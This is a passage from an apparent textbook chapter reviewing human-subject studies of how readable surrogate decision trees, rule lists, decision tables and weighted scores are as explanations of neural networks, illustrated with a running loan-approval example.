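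In the first experiment, the proxy task, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 worked alone, 19 saw the AI's recommendation without an explanation, and 65 saw it with both kinds of explanation. The table compares the two kinds of explanation, with trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

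| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the AI's decision* | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| *Making one's own decision* | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

In the first experiment, people predicted the AI's decisions and preferred the similar meals. In the second, people made their own decisions and preferred the ingredient lists. They also trusted the lists more, even though the lists left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A developer who relied on ratings from either experiment would have missed this problem.

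Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the cause is how much effort each task requires. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but when they judge a meal themselves, they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. A third study fits this account. Eleven people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the first experiment, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention.

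The evidence that ratings depend on the task is stronger than the evidence that proxy tasks mispredict performance. The two kinds of explanation led to equal accuracy in the first experiment and to no significant difference in overall accuracy in the second. A difference appeared only when the AI was wrong, which happened three times per person for each kind of explanation. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

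The second experiment also tested whether the explanations were useful at all. People were right 46 percent of the time on their own, 68 percent with the AI's recommendation, and 74 percent with an explanation as well. The explanations helped, but anyone who had accepted every recommendation would have scored 75 percent.

Simulation questions about a surrogate tree are a proxy task because they force people to read the tree. High scores are good evidence that people can read it when they have to. To find out whether the tree helps loan officers, researchers would need to let the officers make the lending decisions, leave them free to ignore the tree, and include applicants the network gets wrong.

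## Whether people read trees better than other kinds of model

Researchers often choose trees as surrogates because they assume that people find trees easier to read than other models. To test this, they need to give people a tree and an alternative and ask comparable questions about both. The usual alternatives are rule lists, tables and weighted sums, any of which can express a simple rule.

### One rule in four formats

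The loan tree from the beginning becomes this rule list:

```
If the credit history is not clean, refuse.
Otherwise, if the income is 30,000 or more, grant.
Otherwise, if there is a second earner, grant.
Otherwise, refuse.
```

Each line applies only if no earlier line has decided the application. Someone who reads only the third line would think that a second earner is enough to get a loan, even with a bad credit history.

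A decision table has one row for each leaf of the tree:

| Clean history | Income of 30,000 or more | Second earner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | any | any | refuse |
| yes | yes | any | grant |
| yes | no | yes | grant |
| yes | no | no | refuse |

Decision tables are older than explainable AI. *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree* (Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues, 1992) reports that systems analysts use both tables and trees to show conditional logic to programmers and to check it with users.

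The last format is the weighted sum from the one-unit loan network, written as points. An applicant gets 4 points for a clean history and 2 for each of the other conditions, and anyone with more than 5 points gets a loan.

All four formats give the same decision for every applicant, so as surrogates they would have the same fidelity, but they make different questions easy to answer. The points show at a glance that a clean history counts for more than a second earner. A reader of the tree can see which applicants a second earner makes a difference for by looking at the branch that tests for one, but a reader of the points has to work out who would have more than 3 points but no more than 5 without a second earner.

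Some rules are also much shorter in one format than in another. The rule "at least two of three conditions" takes five internal nodes in an ordinary tree, because two of the three questions appear twice. As a score, it needs only one point per condition and a threshold of two. In their review of earlier work, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, 2014) mention such repetition as a drawback of trees, and count the diagram and the independence of its branches among the advantages.

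### Trees and worksheets

The largest comparison of a decision tree with models that require arithmetic is by Slack and colleagues, who analysed the answers of 930 people with at least a high school education. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network. For each model, they calculated the output for one input and then said what the output would be after a small change to that input. The models had two to five features and were all 100 percent accurate on their test data, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the results.

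Participants received the tree as an ordinary diagram. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the products and a constant. They then put the total $t$ into $1/(1 + 2.7^{-t})$, using a search engine if necessary, and answered "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. For the network, they had a similar worksheet for each unit, with one page per layer.

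| Correct answers out of 930 | Tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| What-if question | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

The tree's lead over each of the other models was statistically significant in all three rows. People did significantly better with logistic regression than with the network on the what-if question and on getting both answers right, but not on simulation. Their answers to the what-if question about the network were not significantly better than chance.

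People who guessed would be right half the time, so the 77 percent of correct answers for the tree overstates how many people knew its output. Corrected for guessing, the share who knew the output is about 54 percent for the tree, 27 percent for logistic regression and 20 percent for the network.

The row for both answers supports this reading. Someone who guesses twice is right both times in a quarter of cases, and correcting for this in the same way gives estimates of 52 percent for the tree and 28 percent for logistic regression. These are so close to the estimates from the other rows that most participants may have either understood a format and answered both questions correctly, or not understood it and guessed. If so, about twice as many people could use the tree as could use the logistic regression. The estimates are rough, because someone who knows how to read the tree but takes one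 wrong turn will also reach the right answer about half the time.

Slack and colleagues set no limit on the depth of their trees. In the example they print, one input reaches its leaf after five tests and another after ten. More people could probably follow the loan tree, which requires at most three tests.

The worksheets probably account for part of the tree's lead. The tree required no multiplication, while a logistic regression with five features required five multiplications, and a two-feature network that the paper prints in full required 18. Participants who made an arithmetic mistake could get the wrong answer even if they understood the model.

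The final step of the worksheet was also unnecessary. As in the one-unit loan network, only the sign of the total matters, so people could have stopped once they had the total. Instead they had to enter an exponent with a minus sign in front of a total that might itself be negative, and getting the sign wrong reverses the answer.

On the what-if question, participants saw their earlier calculations, including any mistakes, but had no blank spaces for new ones. They could still follow the tree again from the root. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the worksheet tasks at all. They also suspect that the worksheets for logistic regression and the network were so alike that they may have hidden a difference between the two models.

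A worksheet is a reasonable way to test whether untrained people can run a neural network by hand, because they could hardly start without one. But for logistic regression, a score that adds small whole numbers, like the points for the loan, would have been a stronger competitor to the tree. The experiment shows that people follow a diagram more reliably than they carry out a written calculation with decimals, but not that they follow it more reliably than they add up points.

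A fault in the survey is too small to matter much. The questionnaire ended early for people who received two of the eight inputs for one tree, so the results leave those inputs out. If each of the 32 tree inputs across the four datasets had gone to equally many people, and everyone had got the two omitted ones wrong, the simulation score for trees would have been 72 percent, still well above the 64 percent for logistic regression.

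### Trees, rules and tables

Bastani and colleagues compared trees with rules, which require no arithmetic. Their participants were 46 graduate students who could program and had a background in machine learning. In the first part, each student answered five questions about a tree with 31 nodes and five about a rule list, both extracted from the random forest for diabetes risk. The order was random, and students could skip a question if they had no answer after a minute or two.

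Students answered some questions about how the model would classify one patient and others about groups, such as which patients a hospital should enrol in a stop-smoking programme to reduce diabetes risk. To answer the smoking question, they had to find the part of the model where smoking affected the classification.

The students did better with the tree ($p = 0.02$), although it was much larger than the rule list. One question required them to see that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients on arthritis medication. Only 65 percent (about 30 students) got this right, compared with 91 percent (about 42) for the corresponding question about the tree. Since the same students answered both versions, at least 12 must have got the tree question right and the list question wrong.

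The likely cause is the word "otherwise", which means that a reader of a rule list has to work through all the earlier lines to know whether a line applies to a patient. In a tree, the path to a leaf shows every condition that matters. Bastani and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same difficulty with rule lists.

The second part of their study fits this explanation. It compared a 15-node tree with a decision set, which is a collection of if-then rules not chained together by "otherwise". Both described the controller that balances a pole on a cart. Two of the three questions were about symmetry, such as whether the controller's action depends on the cart's position, which in theory it should not. The students again did at least as well with the tree, but the difference was not significant. With 46 people and three questions, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

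The tree and the rules were fitted to the black box by different algorithms, so they differed in content as well as format. The researchers also had to adapt each question to the model it was about. The smoking question therefore had different right answers for the tree and the list, and one version may have been harder for reasons unrelated to format. Comparing the loan tree with the rule list above would avoid this problem, because they describe the same decisions.

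The difference in content affected how accurately the tree and the rule list described the forest. Bastani and colleagues checked four of the five diabetes questions against the forest. The tree's answers were right on all four and the rule list's on three, so a student who read the list perfectly would still have been wrong about the forest on one question.

Trees did not do best in every comparison. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues had students solve problems with decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. (An oblique rule tests a weighted combination of features, like the inequalities in trees that reproduce a network exactly.) Students were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables than with the other formats, and afterwards voted them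 the easiest to use.

According to the summary by Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were inexperienced users who found questions about the model's logic considerably harder than classifying a new case. The experiment also found only limited support for the idea that people do best when the format suits the type of question.

A table may be easier because each feature has its own column, so readers can look up an applicant's values in a fixed order. In a tree, the next question depends on the last answer. Huysmans and colleagues' result is a reason to question whether a diagram is the best way to show a tree. It is not a reason to stop extracting trees, because anyone can turn a finished tree into a table without changing its fidelity by writing one row per leaf, as with the loan tree.

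Tables may lose their advantage when a tree uses many features. The diabetes tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves and 15 tests. If most of those tests use different features, the table needs up to 15 columns, and most of its cells contain "any".

### What ratings add

In *User-oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability*, Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students to compare how understandable various models were, but did not test whether the students understood them. The researchers then used the analytic hierarchy process, which turns pairwise comparisons into a ranking. For example, if someone finds model A twice as understandable as B, and B three times as understandable as C, the scores are in the ratio 6:3:1, or 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Trees ranked as more understandable than rules.

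Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019), in *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, treat users' errors, the time they take and their opinions as different ways of measuring interpretability. Allahyari and Lavesson's result is based on opinions, so it shows that students felt they understood trees better but not that they read them more accurately.

Opinions may also depend on a model's content. Piltaver and colleagues suspect that participants rated some of the simple trees in this study as less comprehensible because the trees contradicted what they already knew. If so, the ratings partly measured plausibility. The trees and rules came from several learning algorithms, so the students may have favoured trees because of differences in content.

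Ratings are still useful for predicting whether people will bother to read an explanation. A loan officer who finds rule lists tiresome may ignore them at work, even if she could answer every question about them in an experiment.

The format people prefer can vary with their profession. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four formats for a scoring model for loans and online fraud, none of them a tree. One was a mathematical product of features, two used points, and one was a "directional rule". In every format, between 92 and 100 percent of answers about how a given condition affects the prediction were correct, so the question was too easy to show which format people understood best.

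Preferences did differ between the groups. Finance and risk professionals chose the directional rule in 57 percent of assessments and a points format in 29 percent, while AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18 percent and a points format in 72 percent. The format that looks clearest to a team of AI researchers may well not be the one a bank's risk department would prefer.

### Trees and weights as surrogates

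In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had people use a surrogate to predict a neural network's output, whereas participants in the experiments on tables, rules and worksheets answered questions about the model they were shown. Some people saw a decision tree fitted to the network, some the weights of a linear surrogate, and others a hybrid of the two. The 340 participants completed 27,600 trials, or about 81 each.

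One network rated wines from their chemistry, and the other separated edible from poisonous mushrooms. Each used six features. In a preliminary study, the researchers replaced the class names with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not rely on what they knew about mushrooms. Participants had to predict the network's answer for a given case, and also to change one feature to switch the answer.

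Which format worked better depended on the data. Weights helped most with the wines, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear. People found it harder to change the answer than to predict it.

The results may have split because people found the weights easier to read for wine and the tree easier to read for mushrooms. Another possible reason is that a linear surrogate matches a nearly linear network better, so people who read both surrogates equally well would still predict the network's answers better from the weights. Scoring each answer against both the network and the surrogate the person was reading would separate these explanations.

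Participants predicted significantly less accurately with the tree when they had to work from memory than when they could see it, but there was no such drop with the weights. The same could plausibly happen in the loan example, because "history counts double" is easier to remember than a tree's thresholds and the order of its tests. A loan officer who saw the tree once in a training session might therefore predict less accurately, but an auditor with the diagram on the desk would not.

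The study also casts some doubt on worksheets as a test of linear models. In the preliminary study, 24 undergraduates thought aloud while using the surrogates. Some of those given weights estimated the sum, and others went by how much individual features contributed. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' later analysis suggests that estimating the sum worked less well when the numbers were large. Slack and colleagues' worksheets, by contrast, required people to calculate.

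Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe earlier results on rules and weights that were just as mixed. In some prediction tasks, people did better and needed less effort with anchors, rules that each explain a single prediction. A broader study found that LIME's weights helped people predict a model's outputs more than rules did. When the question was how to change an output, one study found no clear advantage for either, and another, on editing text, found an advantage for weights.

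Mutahar and Miller compared TreeICE with its linear predecessor on images, and the tree did better. The task was to recognise bird species, which few participants would know much about. A species may be easy to describe with a short series of yes/no questions about its parts, which suits a tree, so the result may not carry over to loan scores.

### Why the studies disagree

Many of these results are compatible, since trees can be easier to use than rule lists and worksheets but harder than tables. However, we cannot combine the results into a single ranking of formats, because each study used different models, questions and people.

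The results on trees and linear models conflict, partly because a nearly linear relationship takes few weights in a linear model but many tests in a tree. The results also depend on presentation, since a linear model can appear as a worksheet with decimals or as a handful of points, and on whether people can see the explanation while they answer. The type of question may matter less than the loan example suggests, because Huysmans and colleagues found limited support for matching formats to questions.

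Participants' training differed too. Programmers are used to "otherwise" and still had trouble with it, so untrained readers might find rule lists even harder. Most of the smaller studies recruited students. Bibal and colleagues defend this in some cases, because students on the same course have similar knowledge, which makes differences between formats easier to detect. But studying students does not show which format suits doctors or loan officers. *How Simple Can It Get?* tested finance professionals, who are closer to the intended readers, but did not show them any trees.

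The experiments consistently show that people looking at a tree can work out individual decisions correctly more often than by guessing. They do this better with trees than with decimal worksheets, and trained readers do it at least as well with trees as with the rules that Bastani and colleagues tested. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that trees are the most readable kind of model. A bank that has extracted a tree could show half of its loan officers the diagram and the other half the equivalent table, and ask both groups the same questions. If its network is close to linear, the bank should also test a points score.

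## What makes one tree easier to understand than another

An extraction algorithm can usually produce several trees, of different sizes or with different tests, that match a network about equally well. If some of these trees are much easier to read than others, a bank can choose an easy one and lose little fidelity.

### Size and question depth

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues gave people trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish. Their survey had 98 questions. All 69 participants classified animals, and 52 went on to the other tasks. Each person worked with many trees, so the researchers could compare the same person's results across trees.

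| Task | What people had to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find an animal's class from a list of its properties | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which properties would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which would not matter for the animal to end up in a different class | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% |
| Discover | Find the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as birds that cannot fly | 72.8% |

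The classification score is much higher than the 77 percent that Slack and colleagues measured for trees. Piltaver and colleagues' participants all studied or worked in computing, and they had to get a practice question right before each task.

Experience mattered most on the discovery task. The 19 experts, who had doctorates in data mining, found the unusual property 89 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the 26 students. On the explanation task, the experts scored 96 percent and the students 83 percent. The two groups did equally well at checking statements, and both classified animals almost perfectly. A bank that tests its staff only on classifying individual applications could therefore miss that many of them cannot find a pattern in the tree.

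The strongest influence on speed was question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needs to answer the question. In the loan tree, a question about an applicant with a bad credit history has a depth of 1, because the first test gives the answer. A question about an applicant with a clean history, an income of 24,000 and a second earner has a depth of 3. When people classified animals, they took significantly longer on deeper questions in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated them significantly harder in 16. Accuracy did not change on this easy task. On the other tasks, it tended to fall as questions got deeper, but not significantly. Extra leaves also slowed people down, mainly on nontrivial questions.

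At the end of the survey, people rated how hard 11 of the trees were to understand. The average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with the depth of the tree. These figures are rough because there were so few trees. The usual 95 percent interval runs from 0.89 to 0.99 for leaves and from about zero to 0.87 for depth. Depth also seemed to matter little when people directly compared two trees with nine leaves each, one with two levels and the other with four. Thirty-five percent saw no difference in difficulty. Only 29 percent saw more than a slight difference, and they were split over which tree was easier.

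Tree depth and question depth can have such different effects because a tree's depth describes only its longest path, which most cases may never take. A more useful figure for someone who handles one case after another is the average number of tests,

$$\bar{d} = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \, d_\ell$$

where $d_\ell$ is the depth of leaf $\ell$ and $w_\ell$ is the share of cases that reach it. Suppose half of the bank's applicants have a bad credit history, 30 percent have a clean one and a high income, and the remaining 20 percent need the question about a second earner. The loan tree then takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 tests on average. A tree that starts with the second earner can express the same rule, but it has five leaves instead of four and every applicant takes at least two tests.

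Piltaver and colleagues proposed a measure that, for trees with two branches at every node, is twice the average number of tests. It correlated with people's ratings at 0.94, no better than the number of leaves did. This is not surprising, since people were rating the whole tree. The number of leaves should matter most to an auditor who has to read every branch, and the average number of tests to a loan officer who follows one path for each applicant.

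### Trees that let the reader stop early

Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, compared two trees that use the same three tests in the same order and always give the same answer. Their 186 participants played soldiers at a checkpoint and judged from videos whether an approaching vehicle was a threat. One group learned this tree:

```
More than one person in the vehicle?
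├─ yes → let pass
└─ no  → Slowing down or stopping?
         ├─ no  → threat
         └─ yes → Any other sign of danger?
                  ├─ yes → threat
                  └─ no  → let pass
```

A tree like this, with an answer available after every test, is called a fast-and-frugal tree. Another group learned a complete tree, which always uses all three questions and has eight leaves. The last group learned a risk table that lists the eight combinations. Everyone practised until they had classified each combination correctly five times in a row, which takes at least 40 rounds. About 15 minutes later, they were asked without warning to reproduce what they had learned.

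| | Fast-and-frugal tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rounds needed | 47.0 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Average error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| People with perfect recall | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

Most of the differences between the two trees are small according to the paper's statistics, although the abstract describes all the effects as large. These gains are still worth having, since the shorter tree loses no accuracy or fidelity. The fast-and-frugal tree has half as many leaves and, with all eight combinations equally common, needs an average of 1.75 tests instead of three, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fewer leaves from that of fewer tests. Hardly any participants had military experience, so the results might differ for trained soldiers.

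### Tests that an answer does not need

The complete tree has further tests on the branch where several people are in the vehicle, although every leaf on that branch is "let pass". Pruning can merge those leaves. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) showed that some unnecessary tests remain even in a tree that cannot be pruned further.

Their simplest example is a tree for the rule "$x_1$ or $x_2$", which answers yes if at least one of two conditions holds. The tree tests $x_1$ first and, if $x_1$ is false, tests $x_2$. A case with $x_1$ false and $x_2$ true follows the path "$x_1$ is false and $x_2$ is true, so yes". As an explanation, this path is longer than necessary, because $x_2$ alone is enough for a yes. But the test of $x_1$ can't be removed from the tree, because other cases need it.

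The loan tree has the same flaw on two of its four paths. One path grants a loan to people with a clean history, an income under 30,000 and a second earner. The low income is unnecessary, because anyone with a clean history and a second earner gets the loan. Someone who reads the path as a list of reasons might think that a higher income would have hurt the application. Another path refuses people with a clean history, a low income and no second earner. The clean history is unnecessary there, because these applicants would also be refused with a bad one.

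To find such conditions, we remove one condition from the path and check every path that leads to a different answer. If each of those paths still contradicts at least one remaining condition, the removed condition was unnecessary. For example, suppose a path grants a loan to someone with a clean history, a low income and a second earner. One of the two refusal paths requires a bad history and the other requires no second earner, so both remain impossible without the income condition. Removing the clean history condition would make the bad-history path possible, so that condition has to stay. Repeating the check until no more conditions can be removed leaves a smallest sufficient set, in the sense that without any one of its conditions, the rest would no longer guarantee the answer.

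The excess can be as large as one likes. Suppose a rule pairs up $n$ yes/no features and answers yes if both features in any pair hold:

$$f(x) = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee \dots \vee (x_{n-1} \wedge x_n)$$

If only the last pair holds, and the first feature of every other pair is true, a tree that tests the features in order must test all $n$ of them, even though the last two are enough to determine the answer. With 20 features, the path is ten times as long as necessary.

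Such paths are common in practice. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) found them in textbook examples and in trees that an algorithm had proved to be optimal. In some of the trees they learned from public datasets, such paths covered up to 98 percent of all possible inputs. They also proved that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without such paths. A computer can shorten the explanations in negligible time.

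Both papers equate interpretability with short explanations and conclude that trees often lack it. Neither tested this on people. Answering one extra question does little harm to a reader who only wants to know what the tree will decide. It does harm when people treat the path as the reasons for a decision. The experiment with animals offers some indirect evidence of this. People made about five times as many mistakes on its explanation task, which required them to recognise irrelevant properties, as on classification.

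When the tree is a surrogate, the shortened explanation guarantees only the tree's answer. If the tree would grant the loan at any income, the network might still refuse it at some incomes, so the bank should vary the applicant's income and query the network before telling anyone that income made no difference.

### Familiar features and newly defined concepts

Two trees of the same size can also split on different features. Trepan Reloaded, Confalonieri and colleagues' version of TREPAN, favours features that correspond to general concepts, on the theory that people find these easier to understand. It takes the concepts from an ontology, which records, for example, that "male" and "female" fall under "gender" and that "gender" falls under "quality".

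TREPAN chooses its tests by a measure of information known as information gain. Trepan Reloaded multiplies the gain of each feature $X$ by a weight:

$$\text{IG}'(X) = \text{IG}(X) \times \frac{\log s(X)}{\log s}$$

Here $s$ is the number of concepts in the ontology and $s(X)$ is the number that fall under $X$, including $X$ itself. In an ontology of 13 concepts, a specific feature that covers two of them gets a weight of 0.27, and a more general one that covers six gets 0.70. If their gains are 0.20 and 0.10, the weighted gains are 0.054 and 0.070, so the algorithm chooses the general feature even though it separates the cases only half as well. A feature outside the ontology gets a weight of zero.

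Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network on loan applications and another on heart-disease data. They used two algorithms to extract trees from each network, and each algorithm produced three trees of different sizes. They recruited 63 students, friends and acquaintances. Each person worked with the six trees from one of the networks, without knowing which algorithm had produced which tree. In the last task, people saw only one tree from each algorithm and had to say what someone could do to get a different decision.

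| Task | TREPAN | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% correct, 43 seconds | 94% correct, 24 seconds |
| Judge a statement about the tree | 78% correct, 28 seconds | 90% correct, 21 seconds |
| Find a way to change the outcome | 49% correct, 117 seconds | 67% correct, 58 seconds |

The new trees matched the networks almost as well as TREPAN's did. Average fidelity fell by 0.1 percentage points on the loan data and 1.1 points on the heart data. The new trees were also slightly simpler, but their advantage in the first two tasks remained after the researchers accounted for that.

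These are large improvements for such a small loss of fidelity, but they come from only 12 trees. The analysis accounted for differences between people but not between trees, so a few unusually confusing TREPAN trees could explain part of the gap. The sample was also unusual, since 28 of the 63 participants had a doctorate and some knew the researchers personally. Repeating the study with many more trees and with ordinary loan officers would be much more convincing.

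The method poses a more serious problem for anyone auditing a network. The loan ontology had no entries for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could not test either feature in its trees. One of its small loan trees tests gender first, which the paper attributes to gender being a general concept in the ontology. An auditor could easily take that tree as evidence that the network decides mainly by gender. Fidelity hardly changed, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. An auditor should check that the ontology covers every feature the network receives, and compare the resulting tree with an ordinary TREPAN tree.

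General concepts can only help readers who already know them. Lage and colleagues studied concepts defined within the explanation. For example, a set of loan rules might define "overstretched" as having an income under 30,000 and no second earner, then use that word in several rules, or it might write out both conditions each time. The researchers tested such choices in their experiments with imaginary aliens, using decision sets rather than trees. They ran each experiment once with rules about medicines and once with rules about food, and analysed the answers of 52 to 70 people each time. The table shows how many more seconds people took to answer correctly with each change.

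| Change to the rules | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining the concepts separately instead of writing them out | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from one concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while repeating the conditions five times instead of twice added three to six. New concepts had significant effects in both versions, length in only one, and repetition in neither. Separate definitions also made the rules three lines longer on average, but each line added only about a second, so the extra length explains only a small part of the delay.

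Names slowed people down, which may seem odd because programmers usually name anything they use repeatedly. The likely reason is that readers had to find the definition, work out whether it applied, and then return to the rule. Every concept in the experiment was new and necessary for the answer. A loan officer who uses the word "overstretched" every day would not need to look it up, and might well be faster with it.

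The results suggest that a tree may be easier to understand if it repeats a familiar test in two branches than if it uses a new combined test to avoid the repetition. This is relevant to TREPAN's $m$-of-$n$ tests, because a node with nine conditions is close to being a new, unnamed concept.

### Explanations that people understand and explanations that they accept

People can understand an explanation and still not believe it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. They call it more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. One of their example rules predicts a high quality of life in cities with at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. Anyone with the figures can apply this rule,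 but few people would accept it.

In five online experiments, 390 people made 2,958 judgements. The first experiment tested the common assumption that people prefer short rules. Participants saw pairs of rules of similar quality but different lengths, and chose the more plausible rule in each pair. The table gives the rank correlation between length and preference, which would be negative if people preferred shorter rules.

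| Subject | Judgements | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 |

People did not favour shorter rules on any subject, and they significantly preferred longer ones for cities and mushrooms. A rule that classifies a mushroom as poisonous by smell alone may seem too simple, while one that also includes the gills, ring and stalk sounds more like a real description. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

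Part of the preference for longer rules may come from a mistake about probability. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a woman who had been politically active as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some people may also misread "and" as adding groups together, as in "friends and colleagues". Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with entry questions to check whether people understood "and" in the logical sense. The preference disappeared for cities, but for mushrooms it only fell from 0.37 to 0.28. The new questions also excluded many more people, so those who remained may have been more careful readers.

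These results are consistent with the finding that trees with fewer leaves are easier to comprehend. Piltaver and colleagues' participants judged how easy a whole tree was to use, and over 90 percent found a tree with four leaves more comprehensible than one with ten. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead asked which of two single rules was more convincing. An unnecessary condition on a path can make the path both harder to use correctly and more persuasive.

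A surrogate tree should usually put comprehensibility before plausibility. An auditor who finds an implausible test in the tree may have discovered a fault in the network, and a more plausible tree with the same fidelity could hide it. Plausibility matters more when a bank uses the tree directly and has to persuade its staff to follow it, but even then the bank should not add conditions that don't affect the decision.

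### Choosing and drawing a tree

None of these experiments found a size at which trees stop being readable. The ratings cover trees of up to 11 leaves. Confalonieri and colleagues used trees with up to 30 internal nodes, and people made more mistakes as the trees became more complex. About ten leaves is therefore a sensible starting point. If a larger tree matches the network noticeably better, the bank can test both sizes on its own staff, asking about patterns as well as single applicants.

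Among trees with similar fidelity, the one that settles the most common cases near the root will save the most time. An extraction algorithm doesn't always put the tests that settle those cases first, but people can often rearrange the finished tree without changing any of its answers, as the two versions of the loan rule show. The rearranged tree may need more leaves, so it is worth counting them before making the change.

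Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to compare different drawings. A score of 3 means the drawing on the left is much more comprehensible, and 0 means there is no difference.

| Version people preferred | Alternative | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured diagram with pie charts | Plain text | 2.3 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.5 |
| Coloured diagram with pie charts | Plainer diagram | 1.1 |
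| Short branches on the left | Random order | 0.6 |

The pie charts show how the training cases at each node divide among the classes. People had already used the coloured diagrams throughout the survey, which probably helped those diagrams in the comparison. Each score also comes from a single question about preference, so it does not show that people would make fewer mistakes. Still, clear names and a consistent layout have no downside. The layout puts the short branches on the left, where readers of English will look first.

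The wording of labels deserves as much care as the layout. People were slower and less accurate when they checked negated statements, and negation had a larger effect than question depth or the number of leaves. Piltaver and colleagues recommend avoiding it wherever possible. "Clean credit history?" is a better label than "No missed payments?", because answering "no" to the second means there were missed payments.

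Readers can also overlook how uncertain the percentages in a tree's leaves are. When Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how often each rule was right and how many cases it covered, the success rate influenced their preferences but the number of cases did not. In one pair, a rule about films was right in 518 of 995 cases (52 percent) and another in 29 of 55 (53 percent). The margins of error are 3 and 13 points respectively, so the one-point difference doesn't show that the second rule is more accurate. A leaf labeled "matches the network in 40 to 66 percent of cases" would make the uncertainty harder to overlook than a percentage with a count beside it, although the experiment did not test that format.

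## Whether reading the tree helps people understand and use the network

Almost all the experiments on reading trees asked people about the tree itself. Bastani and colleagues extracted their trees from a random forest, but they said their user study was meant to measure how well people understand the extracted model. Slack and colleagues had people run the model they were shown, so there was no other model to understand. In one of the few exceptions, an experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people used a surrogate to predict a neural network's output.

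Reading a tree well is not the same as predicting the network. Suppose a tree with two possible answers has fidelity $F$, and a person reads it correctly in a share $r$ of cases, whether or not it matches the network there. The person predicts the network's answer correctly by reading a matching tree correctly, or by misreading a tree that was wrong anyway:

$$\text{correct predictions} = rF + (1-r)(1-F)$$

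With $r = 0.95$ and $F = 0.90$, this gives 0.86. A perfect reader would reach 0.90 and would be wrong exactly where the tree and the network disagree. To use the network, a loan officer has to judge when to overrule it as well as predict its output.

### Sorting wines with and without a tree

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, tested surrogate trees on 57 psychology students at Cardiff University, in a project funded by Airbus. The students sorted wines into two regions of origin using seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour intensity. The researchers told them that an AI had learned to do this almost perfectly, and asked them to match its performance. One group worked without a tree, and the other three worked with an on-screen tree of one, two or three levels respectively.

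Everyone first sorted 60 wines and learned after each one whether the answer was right. They then sorted 60 without this feedback. Finally, the groups with trees sorted another 60 without feedback or a tree.

All three trees raised accuracy by about the same amount, to well above that of the group without a tree. People with a three-level tree took roughly three times as long over each wine as people with a one-level tree, and most of the increase came with the third level. Zhang and colleagues attribute the equal accuracy to a ceiling effect, meaning that people were already doing so well that a deeper tree could add little. After a pilot, they had made the task easier by dropping one of the three kinds of wine and six of the thirteen measurements.

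People rated their understanding and their trust in the AI higher when the tree was deeper, although accuracy did not rise with depth. People shown a tree with one or two levels trusted the AI less than people shown no tree. Perhaps a single test looked too crude to explain an AI that was supposed to be nearly perfect. But the groups had only about 14 people each, and the paper reports no significance test for this comparison, so the result is weak evidence that simple trees reduce trust.

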